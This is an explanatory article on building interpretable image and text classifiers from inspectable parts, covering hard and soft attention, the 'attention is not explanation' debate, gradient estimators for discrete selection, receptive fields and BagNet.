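# Hard attention and class-conditional feature detection as ways to build neural networks from parts people can inspect

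## What it means to build a classifier from inspectable parts

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one of a fixed set of classes. The most accurate classifiers for images and text are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable weights. Training on labelled examples sets these weights. Anyone with the network's file can read them, but reading them does not explain why the network classified one photograph as "sparrow" and another as "finch".

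Post-hoc explanation uses a second procedure to estimate which parts of the input mattered to a finished network. Researchers have also tried constraining the network before training, so that its prediction comes from parts a person can examine one at a time. Such a constraint is an inductive bias, a built-in preference that makes a network more likely to learn some solutions than others. One example is hard attention, in which the network selects a few image patches or words and uses only those in the calculation that follows. Another is class-conditional feature detection, which finds the pieces of the input that count for or against a given class, usually by giving each class its own detectors.

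### From many positions to one score

An ordinary image classifier works in three steps, which *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis* (Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) describes before proposing a different design. First, a feature extractor turns the image into a grid of vectors, one for each position. The network then pools the grid into a single vector. Finally, it multiplies that vector by each class's weight vector to give the class a score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Class-specific information enters only at this last step. Text classifiers work the same way, with words in place of grid cells and an encoder that adjusts each word's vector based on the words around it.

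Write v_1 to v_N for the vectors at the N positions and w_c for the weight vector of class c. If the pooling step is a plain average, the logit of class c is

z_c = w_c · (v_1 + … + v_N) / N = (w_c·v_1 + … + w_c·v_N) / N

The logit is therefore a sum over positions, and position j's contribution score is w_c·v_j / N. These scores, laid out on the grid, form a class activation map, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They took three well-known image networks and replaced the final layers, which mix information across positions, with average pooling and a single linear layer. They trained the networks on class labels, without boxes showing where the objects were. The maps still located objects with a 37.1% error rate (allowing five guesses per image), compared with 34.2% for an older network trained with boxes.

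The contribution scores add up exactly to the logit, but what we can learn from them about the image depends on what v_j contains. Zhou and colleagues interpret their maps by expecting each unit to respond to some pattern within its receptive field, the region of the input that can affect it. In a deep network, that region can be the whole image. If training led a network to copy the evidence from a bird's head into the vector for an empty bottom-left corner, the scores would still add up to the logit, but the map would highlight that corner even though nothing is there.

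Knowing where the evidence is in an image also leaves much unexplained. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps for one photograph of a dog that look essentially the same, although one gives the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute".

### Soft and hard attention

Attention replaces the plain average with a choice that depends on the input. The network computes a score e_j for each position and converts the scores into weights that are positive and sum to 1:

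α_j = exp(e_j) / (exp(e_1) + … + exp(e_N))

Soft attention passes on the weighted average α_1 v_1 + … + α_N v_N. Hard attention in its simplest form draws one position i, with probability α_i, and passes on only v_i. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015), a paper on image captioning, describes both versions. The weight α_i is the relative importance of position i in the soft version, and the probability that i is the right place to focus in the hard version. Soft attention's output is the average of what hard attention would pass on over many draws. Ordinary gradient descent can train soft attention, but an all-or-nothing choice needs special estimators.

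In this example, which uses invented numbers, a network is given the review "charming but hollow". It classifies a review as positive when the logit is above zero.

| Word | Score e_j | Weight α_j | w·v_j | Contribution α_j (w·v_j) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charming | 1.79 | 0.6 | +2 | +1.2 |
| but | 1.10 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| hollow | 0 | 0.1 | −15 | −1.5 |

The logit is −0.3, so the classifier predicts negative. Deleting "hollow" and rescaling the other two weights to sum to 1 raises the logit to +1.33. "Hollow" had the smallest weight, but it determined the prediction because that weight multiplied a large negative value. A heatmap of the weights would have highlighted "charming" instead.

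Under hard attention, if the network picks "charming", the logit is +2 regardless of the vector in the third position. This guarantee is narrow, because the scores e_j may depend on the whole review, so "hollow" can still influence which word the network picks. If the encoder mixed the three words before the choice, the vector for "charming" also contains some information about "hollow".

### The dispute over attention as explanation

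People read soft attention weights as explanations for years before anyone tested the practice closely. Whether the practice is sound depends on what an explanation is for. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation.

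In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the faithfulness of attention weights in two ways, mostly on networks with a recurrent encoder. In such networks, each word's vector can contain information about every other word. They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, which were how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word and how much it changes when the word is removed. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation with the first measure averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was about 0.65 with an encoder that processed each word separately.

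In their other test, they searched for attention weights for each review that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01. They usually found such weights. In one hostile review, the network had put its weight on "waste". An alternative set put it on "was", and the output stayed at 0.01, a near-certain negative. The two sets of weights therefore can't both identify the word responsible for the output.

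*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) applied a weaker test. It left the encoder aside and examined only whether attention weights rank the vectors that reach the attention layer by their importance to the decision. Serrano and Smith set weights to zero and rescaled the rest. Erasing the single highest weight left the decision unchanged in the vast majority of cases. They then erased vectors one after another until the decision flipped, once in order of attention weight and once in order of the gradient (the output's sensitivity to each weight). In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Many decisions depended on a large number of small weights. When Serrano and Smith removed the encoder, far fewer erasures were enough to flip the decision, and attention ranked the words about as well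 as gradients did.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied mainly to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights. They argued that the network computes attention weights with a component trained together with everything else, so choosing new weights separately for each review gives the search too much freedom. An average IMDB review has 179 words, and hence 179 weights that can be adjusted to produce a single output. They also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. Finally, they checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. On a news task, fixing the weights to be equal lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so such a dataset can't be used to test claims about attention.

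Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while moving the attention weights away from the original ones. On IMDB, one such network kept an F1 score of 0.905 with weights that differed from the originals by 0.615 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. They then fed the new weights to a simple model that reads each word in isolation. It scored 0.700, against 0.863 with equal weights and 0.905 with the original ones, which shows that ordinary attention had learned something about which words matter. They nonetheless concede that their result should worry anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction from attention weights.

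The two camps nearly agree on that narrower question, and the concession matters more than the title for anyone who needs a faithful account. Jain and Wallace, like Serrano and Smith, also trace much of the trouble to the encoder, which spreads each word's signal over many positions. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports later arguments that how useful attention is as an explanation depends heavily on the language task.

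The 2019 experiments had no record of which words should have mattered. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) built artificial inputs of nine segments, where exactly one known segment determines the class. They trained small soft-attention networks on the class labels alone. Two of these networks reached 100% accuracy but gave the highest weight to the right segment only about 67% of the time. In one, the attention part treated the segments that identify one class as background, and the classifying part learned to recognise the resulting blend. High accuracy therefore does not show that attention gives the most weight to the right segment.

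Jain and Wallace themselves named hard attention as a promising way out, because the selected inputs are responsible for the output by construction.

### Five tests for an inspectable part

A network built from inspectable parts can still fail to be interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people once assumed soft attention was inherently interpretable, and they insist that built-in explanations face the same checks as post-hoc ones. For networks built from parts, these checks amount to five questions.

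1. Does the prediction decompose exactly? The scores on show should add up to the logit with nothing left over, or the unselected input should drop out of the calculation entirely.
2. Is each part local? A score attached to a patch or a word should depend on that patch or word, or on a small neighbourhood of known size.
3. Is it tied to a class? In the networks above, a position has one attention weight whatever the class, while its contribution score differs from class to class and can be negative.
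4. Is accuracy kept, compared with a similar network that lacks the constraint?
5. Can people use it, for instance to predict what the model will do or to catch its mistakes?

A class activation map on a deep network meets the exactness and class criteria but not the locality criterion. Soft attention followed by a linear layer also has an exact decomposition, but its terms are the values in the last column of the table above, which people seldom plot.

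Success with users cannot replace the other tests. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions but learn nothing from the highlights about how the model works. Poor results with users are still informative. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) measured how much attention maps improved people's understanding of a model and concluded from the results that attention cannot serve as an explanation.

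### Deletion and insertion

Exactness and locality can follow from a network's architecture, in which case nobody needs to measure them. Researchers test other explanations with interventions. The usual pair for images, deletion and insertion, comes from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). Deletion removes pixels in order of claimed importance, most important first, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A good explanation makes the curve fall early, so a smaller area under it is better. Insertion adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred canvas, and a larger area is better.

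Suppose an image has four patches and the class probability starts at 0.9. Deleting the patches in the order given by one map lowers the probability to 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the area under the curve is about 0.21. Another map's order gives 0.85, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, an area of about 0.58. The first map's area is smaller because it ranks the patch that matters most first.

The main attraction of both measures is that neither depends on a person's judgement of what should have been important. If a network recognises cows by the grass, a map that highlights the grass scores well. Their weakness is that they rely on altered images, which the classifier may misread. Petsiuk and colleagues note that it may mistake an oval region pasted on a plain canvas for a balloon, so they insert regions into a blurred image instead. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in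 a small blurred region from its surroundings.

The two measures can also rank the same maps differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that sharply focused maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, and prefers deletion because it begins with the real image. Text research uses two similar measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how much the prediction changes when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency is how well the prediction is preserved when only those words remain.

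### Whether inspectable parts must cost accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her case is strongest for structured data, where each variable is already meaningful. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data, and correcting those errors helped much more than switching algorithms. For images, she relies on prototype networks, which compare image patches with learned examples of typical parts. She reports that these are about as accurate as the networks they are based on.

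Rudin also offers a general reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. A finite dataset usually permits many different models that perform almost equally well, which she calls the Rashomon set. She suspects that this set, if large and varied, contains some simple models, though they may be hard to find. She therefore argues, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises it, that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model comes close in accuracy.

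Some designers of constrained networks expect them to be less accurate, and measurements support this. Zhou and colleagues found that modifying networks to produce class activation maps lowered performance by 1–2% in most cases. Serrano and Smith found attention most trustworthy in models without an encoder, but these models were also less accurate than those with a recurrent encoder. For the version that processes text sentence by sentence, the difference was 1.5 points on a topic task and 5.7 on Amazon reviews.

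None of this refutes Rudin, who claims that a good interpretable model often exists, because a poor result from one design doesn't rule out the others. But her argument doesn't show that an accurate model exists under a given constraint, and for some constraints it provably does not. For example, a classifier that gives every word a fixed score and adds the scores up needs a positive score for "not" to classify "bad" as negative and "not bad" as positive. It needs a negative score for "not" to classify "good" as positive and "not good" as negative, so no amount of training can make it classify all four correctly. Scoring pairs of words removes the contradiction, but then the smallest part a person can inspect is a pair.

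## How a network learns to make an all-or-nothing selection

Training may fail to find an accurate model that satisfies a constraint, even when one exists. Hard attention makes this failure more likely than most constraints do, because gradients cannot pass through an all-or-nothing choice.

A hard-attention model has a selector, which scores the positions of the input and picks one, and a predictor, which classifies the input from that position. The training labels normally give only the class of each input, not the position that determines it, so the selector has to learn from how well the predictor does with the selected positions.

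### Why the choice blocks the gradient

Gradient descent adjusts each weight in the network according to how much the loss (the measure of error) would change if that weight changed slightly. Backpropagation computes this gradient by multiplying derivatives along the chain of operations from the loss back to the weight. If any derivative in the chain is zero, the whole product is zero, so that chain contributes nothing to the weight's gradient.

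In the review "charming but hollow", the three scores were 1.79, 1.10 and 0. A selector that always takes the highest score picks "charming". Raising the score of "but" to 1.11 doesn't change the choice, so the logit and the loss don't change either. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro and colleagues, 2023) explains that the choice stays constant as the scores vary, except at thresholds where it jumps. The derivative of the choice with respect to the scores is therefore zero almost everywhere. The predictor still trains normally, but the selector gets no training signal.

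One way to train the selection is to draw the position at random. Each draw is still all-or-nothing, but the probability of drawing each position changes smoothly with the scores, and so does the average result over many draws.

### A selector with two patches

Suppose an image has two patches, and the reward is 1 if the selector picks the first and 0 if it picks the second. The selector has a single logit a and picks the first patch with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)). The expected reward is p, and its gradient with respect to a is p(1 − p).

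This gradient is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.1 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01. A selector that strongly favours the wrong patch therefore changes only slightly with each step, even when the gradient is calculated exactly. With a step size of 1, moving from p = 0.1 to p = 0.5 takes about 14 steps, and starting from p = 0.01 takes more than 100.

The remedies differ in how they obtain this gradient or what they replace it with. An estimate is biased if its average differs from the true gradient, and its variance measures how much it changes between random draws.

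### Summing over every choice

The direct remedy is to run the predictor on every position. If position j has probability α_j and earns reward R_j, the expected reward is J = α_1 R_1 + … + α_N R_N, and the gradient for score e_i is

∂J/∂e_i = α_i (R_i − J)

Training raises a position's score if that position's reward is above average. The gradient for this update has no bias and no variance. Niculae and colleagues observe that the method tends to give good results where it is practical to use, and they cite machine translation work in which it performed best.

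This takes one run of the predictor per position, which is manageable for nine patches but infeasible when choices combine. A model that picks one of 196 image regions for each word of a five-word caption has 196^5 possible sets of choices, or about 290 billion.

### REINFORCE

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, needs only one draw. The selector draws position i, the predictor earns R_i, and the estimate of the gradient is

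(R_i − b) × ∂ log α_i / ∂e

where b is a constant called the baseline. For a yes-or-no choice h, this becomes (h − p)(R − b). Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, prove that its average is the true gradient for any constant b. The method also never differentiates the predictor with respect to the choice, so it works even where a blend of two choices would be meaningless.

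The weakness of this estimate is its high variance. In the two-patch example with p = 0.1 and no baseline, the selector picks the first patch one time in ten, and the estimate is then 0.9. The other nine times the reward is zero, so the estimate is too. The average is the correct value, 0.09, but the standard deviation is 0.27, three times the mean. Averaging 81 draws would bring it down to a third of the mean. Hard attention learns slowly at first because the selector rarely picks the useful patch and learns nothing from the other draws.

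A baseline changes the spread of the estimates but not their average. Setting b to the mean reward, 0.1, lowers the standard deviation only to 0.24. Bengio and colleagues derive the best constant, a weighted average of the rewards, which here is 0.9. The estimate then equals 0.09 on every draw. The spread disappears completely only because there are just two patches with fixed rewards. Finding the best constant also requires knowing both patches' rewards, which sampling was meant to avoid, so in practice one estimates it from running averages.

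Bengio and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 2,000 gates, each open about 10% of the time. When trained with this estimator, the gates needed a learning rate 100 times smaller than the rest of the network. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) report in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* that the estimator's variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the sample.

### The straight-through estimator

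The straight-through estimator makes a hard choice when computing the prediction, but treats the choice as a smooth operation when computing the gradient. The simplest version replaces the derivative of the choice with 1. A common variant uses the derivative of softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights.

The straight-through estimator is easy to implement and often has low variance, but it is biased. Bengio and colleagues note that it has the right sign for a single layer of choices, but that this is not guaranteed for several layers. It still had the lowest test error in their digit experiment, 1.39%, compared with 1.89% for the REINFORCE-type estimator.

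The bias arises because the estimator uses the predictor's response to a partial choice, which never occurs. In the two-patch example, let h be 1 for the first patch and 0 for the second. If the predictor computes the reward as h, the softmax variant gives exactly the true gradient, 0.09. If it computes the reward as h², both real choices earn the same reward as before, so the true gradient doesn't change. But the slope is now 2h, so the estimate is 0.18 when the selector picks the first patch and 0 when it picks the second, for an average of 0.018.

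### Gumbel-softmax

Random draws can also take a form that allows differentiation. For each position, take a number u_i uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and compute g_i = −log(−log u_i), which is known as Gumbel noise. Picking the position with the largest log α_i + g_i is the same as drawing position i with probability α_i. Gumbel-softmax replaces "pick the largest" with a softmax at temperature τ:

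y_i = exp((log α_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log α_j + g_j)/τ)

All the randomness is now in g, which doesn't depend on the network's weights, so backpropagation can run through y. Lowering the temperature makes y less of a blend and closer to a hard choice, but it also makes the gradient vary more. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training, but keep it above zero.

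The gradient is exact for the blended model but biased for the model with hard choices. The table shows this for the two-patch example at p = 0.1, where the reward equals the weight on the first patch.

| Method | Average gradient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over both patches | 0.09 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| REINFORCE, baseline 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| REINFORCE, best baseline 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
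| Straight-through, derivative set to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Straight-through, softmax derivative | 0.09 | 0 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | 0.105 | 0.08 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.38 |

A reward this simple makes the straight-through rows look better than they would with a more complex reward, as the h² case showed. The Gumbel-softmax rows show a trade-off between bias and scatter. At τ = 0.1 the bias nearly disappears, but the scatter is worse than with plain REINFORCE.

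Jang and colleagues compared the estimators on a network that fills in the lower half of a handwritten digit through layers of ten-way choices. The loss was 73.1 with REINFORCE, 61.8 with straight-through and 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax. A hybrid that makes hard choices in the forward pass and uses the Gumbel-softmax gradient in the backward pass reached 59.7. The hybrid is the relevant version for hard attention, because plain Gumbel-softmax trains the predictor on blends that contain a little of every position.

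A network can also reach a low loss without making the correct choices. Niculae and colleagues describe an experiment in which the correct hidden choices were known. Smooth blends and straight-through methods predicted about equally well. The blends trained faster and depended less on the starting weights, but they were worse at recovering the correct choices.

### Sparse replacements for softmax

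Softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, propose a replacement that can. Sparsemax returns the set of weights closest to the raw scores, among all sets that are non-negative and sum to 1. In practice, it subtracts a threshold t from every score and sets anything negative to zero:

α_i = max(0, e_i − t), with t chosen so that the weights sum to 1

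For "charming but hollow", the threshold is 0.945. The three words get weights of 0.845, 0.155 and 0, in order, where softmax gave them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. "Hollow" drops out of the weighted average, and the logit changes from −0.3 to +1.69.

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, generalise this to a family called entmax. With a shape parameter s above 1, the weights are

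α_i = max(0, (s − 1)e_i − t)^(1/(s−1))

Sparsemax is entmax with s = 2, and softmax is the limit as s approaches 1. Larger values of s give more zeros. At s = 1.5, the three words get weights of 0.74, 0.26 and 0. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) applies entmax to attention over long inputs.

These functions involve no sampling, so backpropagation gives the exact gradient of the model that people will use. Several positions can still share the weight, so the functions don't force a single choice. Martins and Astudillo show that the derivative is zero for every position outside the selected set. If "hollow", the decisive word in the review, received zero weight, training on that review would not directly raise its score. The word could regain weight only if changes to the other scores, or training on other reviews, brought it back above the threshold.

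With two positions, the sparsemax weight of the first is (d + 1)/2, where d is its score minus the other's and lies between −1 and 1. The slope in this range is 0.5, compared with 0.09 for softmax at a weight of 0.1. Below −1 the slope is zero, so learning stops.

### Max-pooling

Max-pooling also makes a hard choice, keeping only the largest of a detector's responses over all positions, but it needs none of these substitutes. If the responses are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the output is 0.9. Slightly raising the 0.9 raises the output by the same amount, and slightly changing either of the others has no effect, so the derivative is 1 at the position with the largest response and 0 elsewhere.

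The gradient reaches the detector in max-pooling because the network selects the winning patch by the same number it passes on. Ordinary hard attention selects by the score e_i but passes on the vector v_i, so the score has no direct effect on the loss. Max-pooling's gradient is exact, with no sampling noise, but it covers only the winning patch. If the detector responds most strongly to the wrong patch, training can weaken that response, but the gradient doesn't show which other patch would have been better.

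### Accurate models that attend to the wrong segment

A selector that receives a gradient may still learn to pick the wrong thing. Pandey and colleagues showed this with nine-segment inputs in a task they call selective dependence classification. The segments that don't determine the class all come from the same background distribution, whatever the class. Below, "correct focus" means the share of inputs for which the right segment gets the highest weight.

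They found three ways for a soft-attention model to be accurate with poor focus. In the first, already described, the selector treats one class's segments as background, even though the network could have represented a perfect selector. In the second, the selector was a linear function too simple to separate the right segments from the background, and the predictor learned to compensate for the selector's mistakes. In the third, the predictor was powerful enough to recognise all six classes from an equal blend of the nine segments, and it learned to do so before the selector had become any good. The finished model gave more weight to background segments for three of the six classes. Like the other two, it reached 100% accuracy, with correct focus of about 70%.

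Hard attention limits such failures when the selector scores each segment separately. If there are k equally common classes, inputs where the selector picks a background segment can add at most 1/k to the accuracy, because background segments contain no information about the class. Correct focus must therefore be at least the accuracy minus 1/k. At 100% accuracy, this minimum is 83% for six classes, which rules out the third failure, but only 67% for three classes. A three-class model can reach that minimum if the selector never picks segments of one class and the predictor answers with that class whenever it sees background. If the selector instead reads all the segments together, the limit disappears, because the selector can encode the answer in its choice of segment. This is called label leakage.

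Pandey and colleagues also tested whether sparser attention improves focus. They made mosaics of nine small photographs, one of which showed a car, a plane or a bird. Replacing softmax with sparsemax raised correct focus from 79.8% to 91.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 95%. Hard attention reached 87.6% correct focus, but its accuracy fell to 92.1%. A penalty that pushed softmax towards sparser weights had almost no effect on focus.

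The gain from sparsemax disappeared in two other settings. When the model averaged processed features instead of raw photographs, correct focus was 85.5% with sparsemax and 86.2% with softmax. On a small dataset of two-dimensional points, it was 77.1% with sparsemax and 77.8% with softmax. The original gain may not have come from sparsity. Spherical softmax, another replacement for softmax, squares each score and divides by the sum of the squares. It reached 91.3% with processed features, the best result in that setting, while spreading noticeable weight over as many segments as softmax did.

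For hard attention on the two-dimensional points, they report 97.3% accuracy with 12.1% correct focus, but these results call for caution. By the argument above, the prediction rule they describe could not exceed about 45% accuracy with so little correct focus, so at least one of the figures must reflect something else.

### Why soft and hard attention learn differently

Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, used the same task to study how selector and predictor influence each other during training. They compared three losses. Write P(x) for the probability that the predictor gives the correct class when it sees x:

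- Soft attention: −log P(α_1 x_1 + … + α_m x_m)
- Hard attention: −(α_1 log P(x_1) + … + α_m log P(x_m))
- Marginal likelihood: −log(α_1 P(x_1) + … + α_m P(x_m))

Marginal likelihood sums over every choice of segment before taking the logarithm, so it measures how probable the correct label is when the selector draws a segment at random.

To separate the selector from the predictor, they froze the selector and trained only the predictor. The frozen selector gave the right segment a fixed weight p and divided the remaining weight equally among the other segments. They then measured how much the loss would fall if p rose by 0.01, which shows how strongly training would push the selector to improve.

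Under soft attention, the predictor could bring the loss close to zero even with p well below 1. The blend still contains the right segment at reduced strength, and the predictor learns to use it. After that, a better selector would hardly lower the loss, so the selector stops improving while its weights are still spread out, which makes soft attention less interpretable.

Under hard attention, the predictor sees one segment at a time, and a share 1 − p of its training comes from background segments that appear with every label. No predictor can fit these, so the loss levels off above zero for any p below 1. When p is small, the predictor barely improves, and a poor predictor gives the selector only a weak training signal. As p grows, that signal gets stronger. As a result, the finished selectors were often confidently right or confidently wrong, with few cases in between.

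Noise of the kind found in REINFORCE does not cause this slow start, because the hard-attention loss above is an exact sum with no sampling. The small factor p(1 − p) cannot explain the difference between soft and hard attention, because it appears in the selector's equation for both in a simplified model that Vashisht and Ramaswamy solve mathematically.

Marginal likelihood did best in the initial comparison, and the two-patch example suggests why. If P is 1 for the first patch and 0 for the second, the objective is log p, whose gradient is 1 − p. At p = 0.1, the gradient is 0.9, ten times that of the expected reward. But marginal likelihood requires running the predictor on every segment.

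Vashisht and Ramaswamy propose a hybrid that needs less computation, which trains with soft attention first and then switches to hard attention. Saccader, an image classifier covered in a later section, also pretrains its selector before using REINFORCE. Vashisht and Ramaswamy gave each method equal computing time. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of test inputs for which the model assigned high confidence to both the right segment and the right class, and the second is accuracy. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs, and HateXplain contains texts in which people marked the words that justify a label such as "hate speech".

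| Task | Hard | Soft | Soft, then hard | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 segments | 37.8 / 63.3 | 37.1 / 75.3 | 59.0 / 76.6 | 62.0 / 77.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 segments | 1.9 / 42.1 | 23.8 / 65.2 | 38.2 / 66.0 | 47.2 / 71.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 segments | 13.6 / 46.6 | 79.2 / 83.2 | 83.2 / 80.0 | 77.5 / 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 segments | 1.7 / 8.2 | 67.0 / 72.2 | 66.8 / 71.0 | 66.5 / 69.0 |
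| HateXplain, simple word vectors | 2.7 / 54.3 | 4.6 / 51.6 | 21.6 / 54.6 | 22.6 / 54.6 |
| HateXplain, self-attention | 23.4 / 49.8 | 9.2 / 49.6 | 24.6 / 49.0 | 19.2 / 44.7 |

Hard attention trained from scratch nearly failed with 20 segments. Equal computing time puts it at a disadvantage because it runs the predictor on every segment, but marginal likelihood does too and performed far better. The hybrid clearly improved on soft attention for CIFAR-10 and HateXplain. Vashisht and Ramaswamy conclude that it does so without affecting accuracy, which slightly overstates the results. On CIFAR-100 with five segments, accuracy fell by 3.2 points, and with 20 segments the hybrid brought no improvement.

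## Limiting how much of the input each part can see

A selector that always picks the patch with the bird's head isolates that patch only if the network computed the patch's vector from that patch alone. If the network computed the vector from the whole photograph, the background is still part of the calculation, and dropping the other vectors does not remove it.

### How context gets into a patch's vector

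Most image networks use convolutions, which compute the new vector at each position from the old vectors at that position and its neighbours. A 3×3 convolution reads a block three positions wide. After several layers, the width of the receptive field in pixels is

r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) × s_l

where k_l is the filter width of layer l and s_l is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in that layer's input. At full resolution, each 3×3 layer adds only two pixels. But networks usually shrink the grid as they go, which makes s_l grow. If every layer halves the grid, the widths are 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127 and 255, so seven layers are enough to cover a standard 224-pixel image.

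Vision transformers cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a vector called a token, and add a class token that collects information for the classification. Self-attention then updates every token with a weighted sum over all tokens. The softmax weights are never exactly zero, so after just one layer each patch token contains information from every patch.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) tested how much information a single token contains. They picked one token at random from each image processed by DINOv2-g, a large transformer, and trained a simple classifier on that token alone. They did this separately for ordinary patch tokens and for outliers, the roughly 2% of tokens whose vectors are about ten times as long as the rest.

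| Token used | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | CUB (200 bird species) | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary patch token | 65.8% | 18.6% | 10.8% |
| One outlier patch token | 69.0% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| Class token | 86.0% | 91.3% | 91.5% |

A random patch of a photograph could hardly be enough to identify one of 1,000 classes two times in three, so even ordinary tokens must contain a good deal of context from the rest of the image. The finer detail needed to tell bird species apart seems to collect in the outliers. These tend to be in uniform background areas, and they hold less information than ordinary tokens about their own pixels and position. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network uses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. A heatmap can therefore highlight an empty patch, such as the bottom-left corner of the imagined bird photograph.

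They added a few empty tokens, called registers, that the network can use as storage instead. The outliers disappeared, and accuracy held steady or rose slightly. Registers make the maps cleaner, but they do not make any token local, because information still passes between patch tokens.

Token length is also not a reliable way to detect the problem. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main findings on DINOv2-g but also found outliers in several smaller models, whereas the original work had tied them mostly to model size. In DINOv2-L, the attention map had a dominant artefact at a token of normal length. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) investigates another route for context, in which the class token gathers information from the whole image and patch tokens then read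 from it.

In large transformers, inspecting the patches may also fail to explain the class token. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) recomputed the class token while letting it read only the patches or only the registers. With only the patches, the recomputed token closely matched the original in smaller models, but the match broke down as the models grew.

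### Where the mask goes

In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) measured how this mixing affects predictions. They trained classifiers on CUB, then tested them on the same birds pasted onto new backgrounds. A separate network, trained on outlines of the birds, supplied a mask for each image. Early masking blanked out the background pixels before the classifier processed the image. Late masking let the classifier process the whole image, then deleted the vectors at background positions. The table gives accuracy on the new backgrounds for a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B) and a vision transformer (ViT-B).

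| Where the background is removed | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 76.2% | 68.4% |
| After the last stage | 78.4% | 74.8% |
| One stage earlier | 80.0% | not tested |
| In the image | 87.0% | 88.8% |

The masks are the same in every row, so the gap between late and early masking comes mainly from background information that had already reached the bird's positions. When the researchers kept the transformer's pretrained weights fixed and trained only the final layer, its accuracy was 76.55% with or without late masking. With fixed weights, the convolutional network behaved more locally. Late masking raised its accuracy from 66.0% to 78.0%, close to the 80.1% it reached with early masking.

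These results are relevant to any model that selects from deep features. Its prediction can depend on the background even when its selection map has every background position switched off. Similarly, if an encoder reads the whole sentence, the vector for one word can carry information about the other words, so selecting that vector doesn't exclude them. This also applies to max-pooling.

### BagNet

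One remedy is to keep the receptive field small throughout. Brendel and Bethge (2019) did this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* by replacing most of the 3×3 convolutions in ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with 1×1 convolutions. A 1×1 convolution has k = 1, so it adds nothing to the sum in the receptive-field formula. By choosing which 3×3 layers to keep, they built versions in which each final vector depends on a patch of 9×9, 17×17 or 33×33 pixels. They called the design BagNet, after older "bag of features" methods that count local features and ignore their arrangement.

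BagNet turns each patch into a vector v_j of 2,048 numbers and then computes the logits as a class activation map does. Unlike in an ordinary class activation map, each v_j provably depends only on one small patch, so the contribution scores are local as well as exact.

Brendel and Bethge measured top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring ones. BagNet reached 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, about the level of AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in image recognition in 2012. With 33-pixel patches it reached 87.6%, compared with about 93% for a standard ResNet-50. BagNet processes about 155 images per second, against 570 for ResNet-50, because its layers shrink the grid less.

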